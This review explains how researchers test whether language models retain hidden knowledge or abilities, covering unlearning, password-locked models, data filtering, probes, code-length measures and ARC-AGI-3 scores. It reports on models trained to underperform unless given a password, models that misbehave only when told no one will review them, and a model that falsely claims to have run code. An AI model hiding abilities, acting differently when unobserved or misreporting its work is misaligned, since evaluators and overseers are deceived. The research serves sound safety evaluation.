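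Writing T in the same form as the text used for unlearning would help, but an outside tester may not know what that text looked like. Yoon and colleagues tried this with a passage from a review of research on two enzymes, one called ACE. They replaced the key terms with nonsense, producing sentences such as "Both caravans contain a characteristic basilican motif". Training on this version restored nearly all the forgotten information, while training on questions phrased like the test restored much less. However, the nonsense version kept some mentions of ACE, so it shared more than sentence structure with the original. A close match isn't always necessary, since Deeb and Roger recovered facts with multiple-choice questions after unlearning them from plain sentences.

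The effect also appeared with knowledge from a model's main training. Yoon and colleagues made another Llama 2 model unlearn material about Harry Potter and tested it on ten questions. Training it on a passage about Harry had little effect, even though the passage contained full or partial answers to five of the questions. Training it on questions and answers about Frodo Baggins, Sherlock Holmes and other characters raised the score much more, sometimes above its level before the unlearning. Recovery alone can't explain a score higher than the original, so some of the gain probably came from practice at answering this kind of question.

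### Models that need a password

For most models, nobody knows for certain which abilities are present but hidden. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created models whose hidden abilities they knew. They trained models with about 7 billion weights to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to bring out the hidden ability by fine-tuning without the password. The score with the password showed how much ability the models already had.

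For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, a single good worked answer often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, needed a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a multiple-choice answer carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

Training on examples from one area of maths also unlocked the others, often even when each area had a different password. A model locked on both code and maths recovered much of its ability in one after training on the other. A tester who didn't know about the hidden abilities might have mistaken this improvement for very fast learning.

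Fine-tuning didn't always work:

- Examples written by a weaker model raised the score above that model's own level, but often left it far below the score with the password. More examples didn't help.
- On a task that involved explaining the mistakes in a piece of code, good reference answers never brought out the full ability, probably because the model couldn't imitate them well. Answers from a copy of the same model trained to do the task well did.
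- Reinforcement learning without worked examples failed or made slow progress when the locked model almost never got an answer right, because it then had almost nothing to reward.
- Examples from a subject outside the locked ones had little effect.

The first of these failures matters most for very capable models. If a model's hidden ability exceeds that of any person, nobody can write good enough examples, and a tester who relies on weak ones will underestimate that ability.

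These figures may also make hidden abilities look easier to find than they usually are. The researchers installed the lock by fine-tuning, and the model had just trained on the good answers, so the ability was easy to bring out. In a small experiment with number puzzles, they built the lock into a model's training from the start, and unlocking it took two to four times as many examples. Abilities that are hidden for other reasons may not depend on a single mechanism.

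In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues locked models in a different way and tested several methods of unlocking them. Fine-tuning was again the most effective, and worked examples in the prompt did fairly well. Activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity directly, was ineffective.

### Counting examples and weights

If one example can bring out a hidden ability but teaching a new one takes thousands, the amount of training needed should help tell them apart. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains why the amounts differ so much. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". The model can already give all three replies, and one worked example shows it which kind the tester wants.

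More generally, choosing among *m* equally likely skills takes log₂ *m* bits, so 10 bits are enough to pick one skill out of 1,024. Teaching 1,000 independent facts, each with four equally likely answers, takes 2,000 bits, because knowing one fact doesn't help predict another.

*Bits That Count* (2026) reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level. In some cases, a single example unlocked much of a model's best performance. Donoway and colleagues, who measure the information by the length of a code, directly tested whether prior knowledge causes the difference. They first taught a model a skill such as multiplication, which cut the information needed for a later task that used the skill by a factor of about 10 to 100. This is better evidence than a comparison between different models, because the researchers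 chose what the model already knew.

A tester can also limit how many weights fine-tuning may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half the gap between a model's original score and its score after full fine-tuning. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of weights, still a tiny share of a model with billions. A hundred 16-bit numbers can hold at most 1,600 bits, far too little to store a large body of new facts.

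But 1,600 bits is plenty for a short instruction such as "reply with one letter". The gap between an untrained and a fully fine-tuned model often comes partly from this kind of practice, as the comparisons of older and newer models on MMLU showed. If a small amount of training is enough, then whatever the model lacked was simple, but that doesn't necessarily mean it already had the ability. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the reply that contains the answer, so that learning the format isn't mistaken for learning the subject.

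Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use a similar limit to look for hidden behaviour rather than hidden knowledge. They trained small Qwen models to behave badly only when the prompt said nobody would review the reply. One model, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten kinds of misleading prompt did not distinguish these models from well-behaved controls.

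The researchers then fine-tuned each model and its control on 450 open examples of the bad behaviour, changing only a random 5% of the trainable weights. All five models with a hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than their controls did. For most behaviours, changing 3–10% of the weights worked best. Neither model learned anything when too few weights were changed. When too many were changed, the control caught up, which meant the training had taught the control the behaviour.

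Kane and colleagues also tried the method on a public model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose responses sometimes include false claims to have run code. An earlier search had found prompts that produced these claims, but none that produced anger at users or recommendations of hard drugs. When they changed 5% of the trainable weights, the false claims about code reached 64% of their level after full training, while the other two behaviours stayed at zero. The difference may not be entirely due to which behaviours were already hidden in the model, because developers probably train models harder against angry outbursts and drug advice than against false claims about code, which would make those two behaviours slower to bring out.

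The method also doesn't measure whether a model *can* do something. In another test, Google's Gemma 3 needed at least 25% of the weights to learn to answer English questions in Greek, against about 5% to learn to express distress, which it was already prone to do. Gemma can already write Greek, so the extra weights weren't needed to teach it the language. The numbers also depend on the comparison. In Kane and colleagues' other test of the same distress, the share needed was 15–25%. A share of weights, like a relearning time, is useful only when compared with a control that went through the same training. Kane and colleagues had known controls or known hidden behaviours to compare against, and they haven't yet tested the method against alternatives in a realistic audit.

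### Why the split works poorly for skills

Splitting facts into T and V works because the facts in T don't imply those in V. The same split doesn't work for skills, which carry over from one problem to another. If a tester trains a model on half of a set of long-division problems and it then solves the other half, the training may have uncovered an ability to divide, or it may have taught the model how, since the training half contains the method needed for the test half. Olmo 3's gains on MuSR puzzles it hadn't practised could likewise reflect a skill it already had or one it learned in training.

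Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test doesn't cover abilities such as coding. To make WMDP usable, they removed questions that tested skills, such as working out what input would make a program return a certain value, along with questions that relied on the same fact. Their deliberately strict filter kept only 785 of the 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity. Such a test can show whether a model still knows scattered facts about cyberattacks, but it gives much less evidence of whether the model could carry one out.

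The definition of removal is also hard to apply to skills. It compares the real world with one in which the answer was different, and nobody can describe a world in which 17 × 24 isn't 408. The definition works better for the arbitrary parts of a skill, such as the names of commands in a programming language. Even then, a model may be able to infer the commands in the test from those in a few training examples.

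For skills, a tester has to compare how much training different models need. The ideal control would be an equally capable model that had never learned the skill. Yoon and colleagues had such a control for their invented authors, because leaving ten authors out of a fine-tuning set is easy. For biology or coding, someone would have to filter the subject out of the main training data and train a new model from scratch, which Deeb and Roger consider impractical. A model that had never read any code might also have missed the practice in logical reasoning that code provides. It could then need more training than the tested model even if the tested model had no hidden ability to code.

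## When removed knowledge is supplied again in the prompt

Two teams have since trained small models from scratch without a chosen subject. They used *data filtering*, in which a program finds and removes text about the subject before training begins. Unlearning instead changes the weights of a finished model. Either method can lower a closed-book score to about the level of guessing, but they support different claims. After unlearning, a developer can say the model no longer answers questions about the subject, though the answers may still be in the weights, as Deeb and Roger found. After filtering, a developer can say the model never learned the subject, provided the filter caught nearly all the text about it.

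### How much filtering removes

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, filtering the data so that the models would lack biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the documents in the main training. The filtered models did no better than guessing on WMDP's biology questions in cloze format, but did about as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects.

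The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about the missing subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added only after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, as one would expect if the weights did not contain it.

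Even so, a higher score after fine-tuning doesn't always mean more knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately false biology documents, scores on the test often rose. They suspect the documents helped the models exploit hints in the questions. On the original WMDP biology questions, for example, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data rather than whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, scored near chance on two medical exams. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computation. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about a 30th of the computation.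 The token-filtered model also needed 13 times as much medical fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model that had unlearned medicine did.

No filter removes all the text it targets. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from short quotations in English documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) says that labelling such large amounts of text accurately is a critical difficulty for data filtering.

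### Why absence from the weights may not be enough

Even a perfect filter would leave a gap, according to Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*. They imagine a model that knows what "big", "striped" and "gallops" mean. It defines a tiger as a big, striped cat and a zebra as something big and striped that gallops. The developer removes "tiger" completely, but the model still needs "big" and "striped" to recognise zebras, so a user can restore the concept with a one-line definition. If M is the original model, M̂ the model after removal and X̂ a set of questions about the removed knowledge, the claim is that some prompt gives

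M̂(prompt + X̂) ≈ M(X̂)

Unlearning can't remove a fact more completely than never having trained on it, so the argument applies equally to filtered models.

Suppose someone invents a chemical notation in which a number gives the length of a chain of carbon atoms and "w" adds an alcohol group at the end. A model trained before then can't say what "2w" means. With the two rules in its prompt, it can work out that 2w is ethanol, the alcohol in wine. It can also say that 2w boils at a higher temperature than 1w (methanol), although neither rule covers boiling points. A closed-book test would have correctly shown that the model didn't know the notation.

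The argument assumes that the user has the missing piece, that it is short enough to put in a prompt, and that the model's remaining knowledge is enough to use it. All three hold for the notation. If the developer had removed all of organic chemistry, the model could still expand "2w" into "two carbon atoms and an alcohol group", but it couldn't predict boiling points. Length matters less now that a prompt can hold a whole book, but a book may not be enough. When Shaw and colleagues moved from Kalamang to a second language, Kanuri, a dictionary and material from a printed grammar raised GPT-4.1's score by only a few points.

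The third premise is the most doubtful, because it depends on how much the developer removes. Shumailov and colleagues reply that removing "big" and "striped" as well would ruin the model's understanding of zebras. They offer no measurements, but later work suggests that unlearning often does this kind of damage. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, wrote safe questions close to the dangerous topics in WMDP. One unlearning method lowered a small model's score on the general exam MMLU by only about 1 point but cut its score on the safe biology questions from 98% to 47%. A model damaged like this might be unable to do much with a fact that a user supplied.

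### Prompts that leave the fact out

Some experiments seem to show that prompts can't restore removed knowledge. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) applied 100 unlearning requests in a row to a model with 6 billion weights. The model's accuracy on the forgotten material fell from 78.90% to zero. Five examples in the prompt raised it only to 0.01%, while brief fine-tuning raised it to 78.21%.

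This result doesn't contradict the argument, because the five examples in the prompt were other items from the forgotten material and didn't contain the missing answers. The unlearning had also damaged the model well beyond that material. At a slightly gentler setting, its accuracy on material it was meant to keep had already fallen from 65.5% to 6.2%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 39.6% to zero. A model in that state would probably struggle to use anything in a prompt. Xu and colleagues limit their conclusion to models that have collapsed in this way.

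Diamant and colleagues also tested models on biology questions they had unlearned, after showing them other questions with answers as examples. In most of their ten combinations of model and unlearning method, scores stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing. In the clear exception, a model's score rose from 26.6% to as much as 55.8%, compared with 65.9% before unlearning. Because the examples were different from the test questions, most of the recovered answers must have come from the model's weights.

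The failures are weaker evidence that the knowledge was gone. One unlearned model got 67% of the safe biology questions right without examples and exactly 25% with them, probably because it gave the same letter every time. The examples stopped it from answering questions it could otherwise answer, so its failure on the dangerous questions with examples shows little about what it knew.

Rewording a prompt can sometimes recover knowledge without supplying examples or any of the missing facts. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) tried this on six unlearning methods and recovered on average 30.7% of the forgotten answers about the Harry Potter books, 51.2% of those about news stories and 54.4% of those on WMDP. The WMDP figure is the least convincing because the test is multiple-choice and the researchers tried several wordings.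 If they counted a question as recovered when any wording worked, lucky guesses would have raised the figure a lot, since three independent guesses among four options include the right one 58% of the time. The other two tests had no options to choose from, so they are better evidence that the facts were still stored.

What a result shows therefore depends on what the tester added to the prompt:

| Added to the prompt | If the model now answers correctly | If it still fails |
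|---|---|---|
| Different wording | The answer was probably in the weights | The answer may be gone, or another wording might work |
| Examples about other facts | The answer was probably in the weights, unless the examples gave clues | The answer may be gone, or the examples may have confused the model |
| The fact itself | The model can use the fact, whether or not it had stored it | The model can't use the fact even when it has it |

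Only the last row tests the argument in *UnUnlearning*.

### Prompts that contain the fact

In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) ran that test on two models that had unlearned facts about fictional authors. They asked each question once on its own and once with the missing fact in the prompt. They were concerned with usefulness rather than danger. A company may have to remove someone's personal records from a model, but that person may still want to paste the records into a prompt and ask about them.

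All six unlearning methods made the models worse at using a removed fact when the prompt supplied it. On Google's Gemma-2B-IT, scores with the fact in the prompt fell by 15.5% to 100% of their original value. One question asked how an author worked his native Kuwait into his writing. The prompt contained the answer, but one unlearned model only repeated the syllable "den". Peng and colleagues suggest that training a model not to produce a fact can also suppress its use of that fact in a prompt.

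They then added a term to the quantity that unlearning tries to minimise:

J = −λ₁F + λ₂R + λ₃C

F is the model's error on the facts to forget, and the minus sign means that training increases it. R is its error on the facts to keep. C, the new term, measures how far the model's answers differ from the original model's when the forgotten fact is in the prompt. The λs set the weight of each term. Minimising C brings the model close to the equality that Shumailov and colleagues described.

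On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores with the fact in the prompt rose from 0.54 to 0.98 on Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen3-8B. For one method, this score rose from below 0.05 to 0.99 on Gemma. Average scores without the fact changed by only about 2 or 3 percentage points, so a tester who asked only closed-book questions would have seen little sign of the change.

The argument needs qualifying because unlearning can leave a model unable to use a fact even when the user supplies it. This is a side effect of the training, not a result of the fact's absence. The invented authors are also an easy case, because the model can answer mostly by repeating the prompt.

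### Filtered models with the source in the prompt

A filtered model was never trained against the missing subject, so it avoids this side effect. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They asked for questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

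In the score equation, filtering had brought *k* close to zero for this subject, but *a* remained high when the source was in the prompt. To lower *a* as well, the team applied *circuit breaking*, which trains a finished model so that text about the subject disrupts its internal activity. Models with this extra training resisted answering even when the abstract contained the answer. None of the defences worked when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the open-book test.

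Whether a high *a* is a fault depends on who can access the source. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a filtered model on its own computers could give trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge and withhold it from everyone else. That wouldn't work for a model with public weights, since anyone can connect it to a search engine. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety research, also warns that a model trained without a dangerous ability may still acquire it through online retrieval.

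But the open-book result supports the argument less than it may appear to. If the abstract makes a question trivial, answering it takes reading comprehension and very little biology. A person with the abstract could answer it too, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a model probably adds little when its user could search for the same material directly. The more worrying case is a user who has the source but can't understand or use it, and these questions don't test for that.

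The medical experiment gives some reason to think that a model with no knowledge of a whole field would be of limited help. When questions contained medical terms, Rathi and Radford's filtered models repeated the terms but almost always misused them. One answer called bone cysts a type of bacteria. However, those models had no textbook in the prompt, and the largest was less than a third the size of O'Brien and colleagues' models. A more capable model might learn much more from the same source.

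### Which claim a closed-book test can support

A low closed-book score can support the claim that a model doesn't supply some knowledge unaided. The tester should try several wordings first, since Zhang, Qian and colleagues recovered many answers that way. The claim is stronger for a filtered model that also resists fine-tuning, because there is less reason to suspect the answers are hidden in the weights.

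A low score without the source doesn't show that a model is unable to help someone who has it, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well once they had the abstracts. To test that claim, a tester has to put the source in the prompt and set tasks that take more than copying from it. The tester also needs to know how well people do with the source alone, because the model has helped only if they do better with both.

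## Measuring how fast a model learns

How much a model helps someone with a source also depends on how much of the source they have. A model might fail a set of chemistry questions with one page of a textbook in its prompt and pass with fifty. A tester can measure this by repeating the test with different amounts of material and plotting the scores as a *learning curve*. A model's *learning speed* is how much its score rises for each unit of help, such as an example, a page, a bit of information or an hour of computation.

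Suppose three models all score 70% with eight worked examples in the prompt:

| Examples | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 70% | 68% | 40% |
| 8 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 64 | 70% | 70% | 95% |

Each curve starts at the score without examples, which is the closest of these figures to stored knowledge. Model P starts at 70% and gains nothing. The slope shows how much each added example helps. Model Q gets nearly all of its gain from two examples, so it probably recognised a task it already knew, while model R improves steadily, which looks more like learning. The ceiling, the score at which more examples stop helping, is 70% for model Q and at least 95% for model R, whose curve may still be rising.

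A learning curve can mislead if it plots a player's average over all the games so far, because that average lags behind current performance. A player who jumps from 20% to 80% after the fifth game still averages only 50% after the tenth. Wang and colleagues plotted this kind of average when they compared models with eight people at Twenty Questions. Their curves still showed changes that a single score would have hidden. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained most from its notes in the first five games, after which its advantage shrank, and DeepSeek-V3 got worse after about five. The people improved noticeably after one game.

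### Learning speed in bits

A learning curve can be reduced to a single number by asking how much a model has to be told. Imagine a sender who has a list of questions with their correct answers, and a receiver who has the questions and a copy of the same model. The sender wants to transmit the answers in as few bits as possible. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of *p*, an efficient code needs −log₂ *p* bits to send it. That is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5, 0.15 bits when it is 0.9 and 6.6 bits when it is 0.01, so confident mistakes are expensive. After each answer, both sides show it to their copies of the model, which then predicts the next one. The total is the *online code length*:

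L = Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, earlier pairs)

Here *xᵢ* is a question, *yᵢ* is its correct answer, and the earlier pairs are the questions and answers already sent.

Take eight yes/no questions and two models. The informed model gives every correct answer a probability of 0.9. The learning model starts by guessing and improves as the answers come in:

| Question | Informed model: probability | Bits | Learning model: probability | Bits |
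|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 6 to 8 | 0.9 each | 0.46 | 0.95 each | 0.22 |
| Total | | 1.2 | | 2.9 |

Guessing throughout would take 8 bits. Both models end up accurate, and the learning model is slightly better on the last three questions. The code length also includes the bits needed for the earlier questions.

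A code can be short because the model already knew the answers or because it learned them quickly. To tell which, the tester can recalculate the code length without showing the model any earlier answers. The informed model would still need 1.2 bits. The learning model would keep giving each correct answer a probability of 0.5 and need 8 bits, so seeing the earlier answers shortened its code by about 5 bits. Donoway and colleagues also use code lengths to compare elicitation and teaching.

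### Probes that learn the task themselves

Researchers began using code lengths because of a similar problem with *probes*, small classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal states. A probe might take the numbers a language model computes for each word in a sentence and predict whether the word is a noun, a verb or something else. If it succeeds, the model's internal states seem to contain that information. But the probe trains on labelled words, so it may have learned how to classify words from those labels instead.

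Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe could learn this way. They used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and 45 classes of word. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random class and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing in ELMo's training could have taught it these classes, so a probe could predict them only by memorising them word by word. They called the gap between the two scores *selectivity*:

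| Probe | Real classes | Random classes | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes did equally well on the real classes, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could memorise almost any labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe was more accurate on the first layer because that layer makes it easier to tell which word is which.

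*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best solution to a control task is pure memorisation, because a word like "love", which can be a noun or a verb in real English, has only one class in the task. A probe that memorises badly may still be good at learning a rule, which the control wouldn't detect. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights, so the score depends on the model as well as the probe. Researchers still use control tasks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents them as a baseline for probes.

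### Code length instead of accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, kept the random classes but replaced accuracy with code length. They trained a probe on 0.1% of the labelled words, used it to encode the labels of the next 0.1%, retrained it on everything sent so far, and continued with increasingly large blocks until they had sent all the labels. Sending the labels without any model would have taken about 5,100 kilobits.

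On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, the real classes took 173 kilobits to send and the random ones took 302. Yet the probe scored 93.7% on the real classes and 96.3% on the random ones, so accuracy alone would suggest that ELMo contained more information about random labels than about English grammar. On the next layer, the real classes took 96 kilobits and the random ones took 515.

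Voita and Titov describe the accuracy on the lowest layer as simply wrong, which seems too harsh. A random class depends only on the word, which the lowest layer identifies. The real class of "love" depends on the rest of the sentence, which that layer lacks, so no probe could get every case right. The code length also shows that the real classes were much easier to learn, presumably because similar words tend to share a class, while each word's random class had to be memorised separately.

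Code length was also more stable. Voita and Titov tried ten versions of the probe on the lowest layer. The code was shorter for the real classes in all ten, even though accuracy was higher for the random classes in eight. They also compared ELMo with a copy whose weights above the lowest layer were random. On the layer just above the lowest, probe accuracy differed by only about 2 points (97.8% against 95.7%), while the code for the random copy was about 50% longer.

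### How the winner changes with more data

Which model has the shorter code still depends on how many questions the tester uses. In the example with eight yes/no questions, the informed model has the shorter code. But if both models keep the probabilities they ended with, the learning model uses about 0.08 fewer bits than the informed model on each further question, and its total code is shorter from question 31 onwards.

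Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, showed that such reversals happen in practice. They trained probes to recognise handwritten digits from three kinds of input: the internal states of a network trained on photographs, the raw pixels, and a compressed version of each image made by a network trained on the digits without labels. They measured error by the average of −ln *p* for the correct digit, where lower is better:

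| Input to the probe | Error with 60 labels | Error with 31,936 labels | Labels needed to reach an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on photographs | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3,395 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 31,936 |
| Compressed images | 0.70 | 0.13 | More than 31,936 |

The compressed images ranked first with 60 labels and last with 31,936. Rankings by code length also changed with the number of labels. With 461 labelled words, ELMo's lowest layer had the shortest code for word classes, but with about 475,000, the next layer's code was 43% shorter than the lowest layer's.

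Whitney and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a target error in advance and counting the labels needed to reach it. Relearning time is a measure of this kind, with training steps in place of labels. Whitney and colleagues also propose adding up only the error above the target, which gives a code length that stops growing once the probe reaches the target. If no probe reaches it, the tester learns that there isn't enough data to choose between the inputs. But the ranking can depend on the target, because the curves still cross. With a target of 0.8 instead of 0.1, the compressed images would have reached it within 60 labels, before either of the other inputs.

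They also criticise mutual information, which Deeb and Roger used to define whether unlearning had removed a fact, because it ignores how hard the information is to extract. A message in cipher has high mutual information with the plan it describes, however hard the cipher is to break. Similarly, a model's weights could, by this definition, contain a fact that no practical amount of fine-tuning would bring out.

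### How much a few labels can teach

Code lengths can also be used to limit how much a tester could have taught by accident. A label chosen from *C* options carries at most log₂ *C* bits, so *k* labels carry at most *k* log₂ *C* bits. If a model gains more bits than that on questions whose answers are independent of one another, the labels can't account for the whole gain.

Suppose a tester fine-tunes a model on 50 multiple-choice questions, each with four options and a single-letter label. The labels carry at most 2 bits each, or 100 bits in total. The model's score on 1,000 other four-option questions about unrelated facts then rises from 25% to 70%. Knowing the answer to one of these questions for certain takes 2 bits. If the model's errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, at 70% accuracy it lacks about 1.36 bits per question. It therefore has about 0.64 bits per question, or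 about 640 in total. At least 540 of those bits must have come from somewhere other than the labels, most likely the model's weights.

This limit is generous, because 50 labels about unrelated facts would teach the model nothing about the other 1,000. It is useful when the tester suspects that the facts overlap but can't say how much. The limit covers only the labels, but the wording of the training questions might also contain useful facts, and a written solution can carry far more information than a letter.

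The same argument doesn't work for rules. Whitney and colleagues give a mathematical example that amounts to a row of switches, some of them secretly connected to a lamp. The lamp is on when an odd number of the connected switches are up. With three switches, a learner can find out which are connected by putting each switch up by itself, and those three results determine the lamp's state in all eight settings. With 20 switches, 20 results are enough for more than a million settings.

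Twenty yes/no results carry 20 bits, exactly enough to specify which of 20 switches are connected. The counting limit still holds, but the million answers aren't independent, so together they contain only 20 bits. A tester who saw a model get all the answers right after 20 examples couldn't conclude that it had known them beforehand. It might have known only that the lamp followed a rule of this kind, and worked out the rest from the examples.

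### Intelligence as learning efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the 2019 paper that introduced the ARC puzzles, François Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce skill by supplying enough training data or building it into the system. He proposed defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, measured across a range of tasks by how much skill a system gains relative to its prior knowledge and experience. Tasks count for more the more they differ from what the system has encountered before. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, applies the same idea to artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

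The first two versions of the test use still puzzles, and current models have nearly solved them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scores 98.5% on the first and 95.8% on the second, according to ARC Prize's results page. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and consists of games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a list of allowed actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The score compares how many actions a system takes on each level with how many people take when playing for the first time. A system gets 100% if it finishes every level in no more actions than the people took. The test fixes the goal and measures how much experience a system needs to reach it, which is close to what Whitney and colleagues recommend.

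Scores on the foundation's unpublished games rose very quickly. The best verified score was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% under the standard conditions and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one move to the next. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the standard scores that the foundation released in December for newer models:

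| Model | Standard conditions | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The models rank differently under the two conditions. Under the standard conditions, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, so its score depends partly on how well it takes notes. OpenAI complained about a similar effect in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). According to the technology news site The Decoder, GPT-5.6 had scored 7.8% in a setup that discarded its reasoning after every action. Keeping the reasoning, and summarising old material instead of cutting it off, tripled its score. ARC Prize replied that it leaves out each company's special settings to keep comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable,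 but ARC Prize's concerns the learning speed of a model with a standard memory, while OpenAI's concerns the learning speed of the system a customer can buy.

Zeng and colleagues went further and reached 99% on the public games without changing any weights. Their software has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything seen so far, and use it to plan. However, when a game scored below 80, they reran it with another model and kept the better result. The human comparison doesn't include a second chance like this.

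Smaller systems can learn the games too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to the foundation's annual competition that was built on an open model and ran on a single graphics card without internet access. The system tries short series of actions and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. Arjmandi's system kept similar notes but failed because its notes were wrong, so the accuracy of the notes matters more than their format.

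Counting actions is only a rough way to measure experience. A screen of 4,096 cells in 16 colours can carry up to 16,384 bits, so one action may bring a great deal of information or almost none. The count also leaves out how long a model thinks between moves. Under the standard conditions, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at a medium reasoning setting and 62.7% at the highest. The highest setting cost about $26,000, compared with $48,000 for the medium one, because the model learned more from each action by thinking longer about it and so finished the games in fewer actions.

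### Whether prior knowledge can be held constant

Chollet's definition measures learning relative to prior knowledge, but no test can hold prior knowledge fully constant. ARC-AGI-3 is designed to limit its influence by using only what the foundation calls core knowledge, basic ideas such as objects and counting that nearly everybody has. Yet the people who set the baseline were new only to these games and had probably played others. The models had been trained on text about thousands of games, and their developers could have trained them on similar ones. None of the training in Frieder's system used the test games, but one entry used weights improved by reinforcement learning before the test, which is also prior practice.

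Besides unequal practice, a learner's starting beliefs also affect how fast it appears to learn. Suppose all the answers follow one rule, and a learner that updates its beliefs perfectly gives that rule a probability of *P* before the test. Its code length for the answers cannot exceed −log₂ *P*, however many questions there are. The limit is 3 bits if *P* is 1 in 8, and about 20 bits if *P* is 1 in a million. Two learners with these starting beliefs would learn by exactly the same method, but one could look nearly seven times as fast because it had thought the rule more likely.

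Removing all prior knowledge wouldn't help. A learner that considered every possible list of answers equally likely would never improve, because the answers it had seen would give it no information about the next one. Even in the lamp example, the learner has to start by assuming that the lamp depends on an odd number of switches.

Even if the objection is right, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than most people on these games. But the objection weakens the claim that the model learns more efficiently than people in general, since its advantage could come from knowing more about games. The drop in the number of actions from one model to the next could also come from either faster learning or more knowledge of games.

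Comparisons are more convincing when the tester controls some of the model's earlier training. Donoway and colleagues did this by teaching a model a skill before measuring how much information it needed for a related task. Testers can also limit what a system knows at the start by training a small model from scratch. Faisal reports that one such model, with 76 million weights, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. That is far below the leading models, but its developer can list everything it trained on.

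## What a test can certify about a model that learns quickly

A tester who wants to show that a model is safe looks for an upper limit, such as a score that the model won't exceed on questions about growing a dangerous virus. But the limit holds only for the information, tools, training and time that the test allowed. With more of these, the model may exceed the limit, and a model that learns fast needs less extra help to do so.

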